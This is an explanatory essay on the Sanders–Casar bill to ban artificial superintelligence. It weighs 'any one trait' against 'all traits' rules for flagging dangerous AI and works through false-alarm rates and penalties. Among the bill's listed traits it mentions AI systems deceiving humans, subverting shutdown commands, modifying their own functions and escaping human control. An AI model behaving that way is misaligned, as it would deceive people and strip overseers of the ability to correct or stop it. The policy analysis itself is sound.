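Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill also lists six precursor traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Earlier, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, said the ban would also cover dangerous abilities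 such as subverting shutdown commands.

One trait is therefore enough, which makes this a disjunctive rule. It resembles the best-domain rule, except that only listed abilities count. Stockfish's superhuman chess is irrelevant, but a specialist that could help someone design a biological weapon might be banned even if it could do nothing else. Some traits don't require much ability. For example, a fairly weak chatbot can deceive somebody, and the reported wording sets no minimum skill level for deception.

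Reason argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading models, because its sponsors said in their own press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. A defender could reply that a model has the first trait, automating AI research, only if it automates all of it, though this wouldn't answer the point about hacking. By Anthropic's figures, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026. A court would have to decide whether 26% is enough, which is another question of aggregation.

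In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the September 3 version of the bill because he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. He does want an AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

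### Why a regulator may care about one ability

A system that scores 200 at hacking and 10 in each of nine other domains averages 29. It would fail any sensible test of breadth, but its weakness in translation and musical pitch wouldn't protect a hospital from a cyberattack, because the person using it could do the other work themselves or use another program for it.

A disjunctive rule is also better at catching a system with a single dangerous ability. Suppose a regulator tests separately for six traits, and each test detects its trait 90% of the time. If a system has only one of the traits, a rule requiring any one positive result will miss it at most 10% of the time, while a rule requiring all six will almost always miss it. But the any-trait rule also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly reports a trait in 5% of harmless systems and the errors are independent, the rule will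 wrongly flag 26% of them.

An earlier Senate bill takes the conjunctive approach. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a programme to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. If a system must meet all three conditions, the programme would focus on broad, independent AI and could overlook a dangerous system with narrower abilities.

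How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a dangerous system is 99 times as harmful as restricting a safe one, a regulator should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. In a contract between two companies, a payment that one loses by mistake usually goes to the other. A wrong verdict moves about the same amount of money in either direction, so there is no obvious reason for a very low threshold. The companies have more to gain from a rule that neither can manipulate. The best-domain rule can be manipulated, because the company that wants a positive verdict can pick whichever ability looks best.

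A false alarm also does more harm when the penalty is heavier. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a very low threshold, since any one of six traits is enough, and carries sentences of up to 20 years in prison. Its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. A regulator could reduce the harm from false alarms and keep most of the protection by letting a single trait trigger an inspection, but requiring stronger evidence of danger before banning the system or prosecuting anyone.
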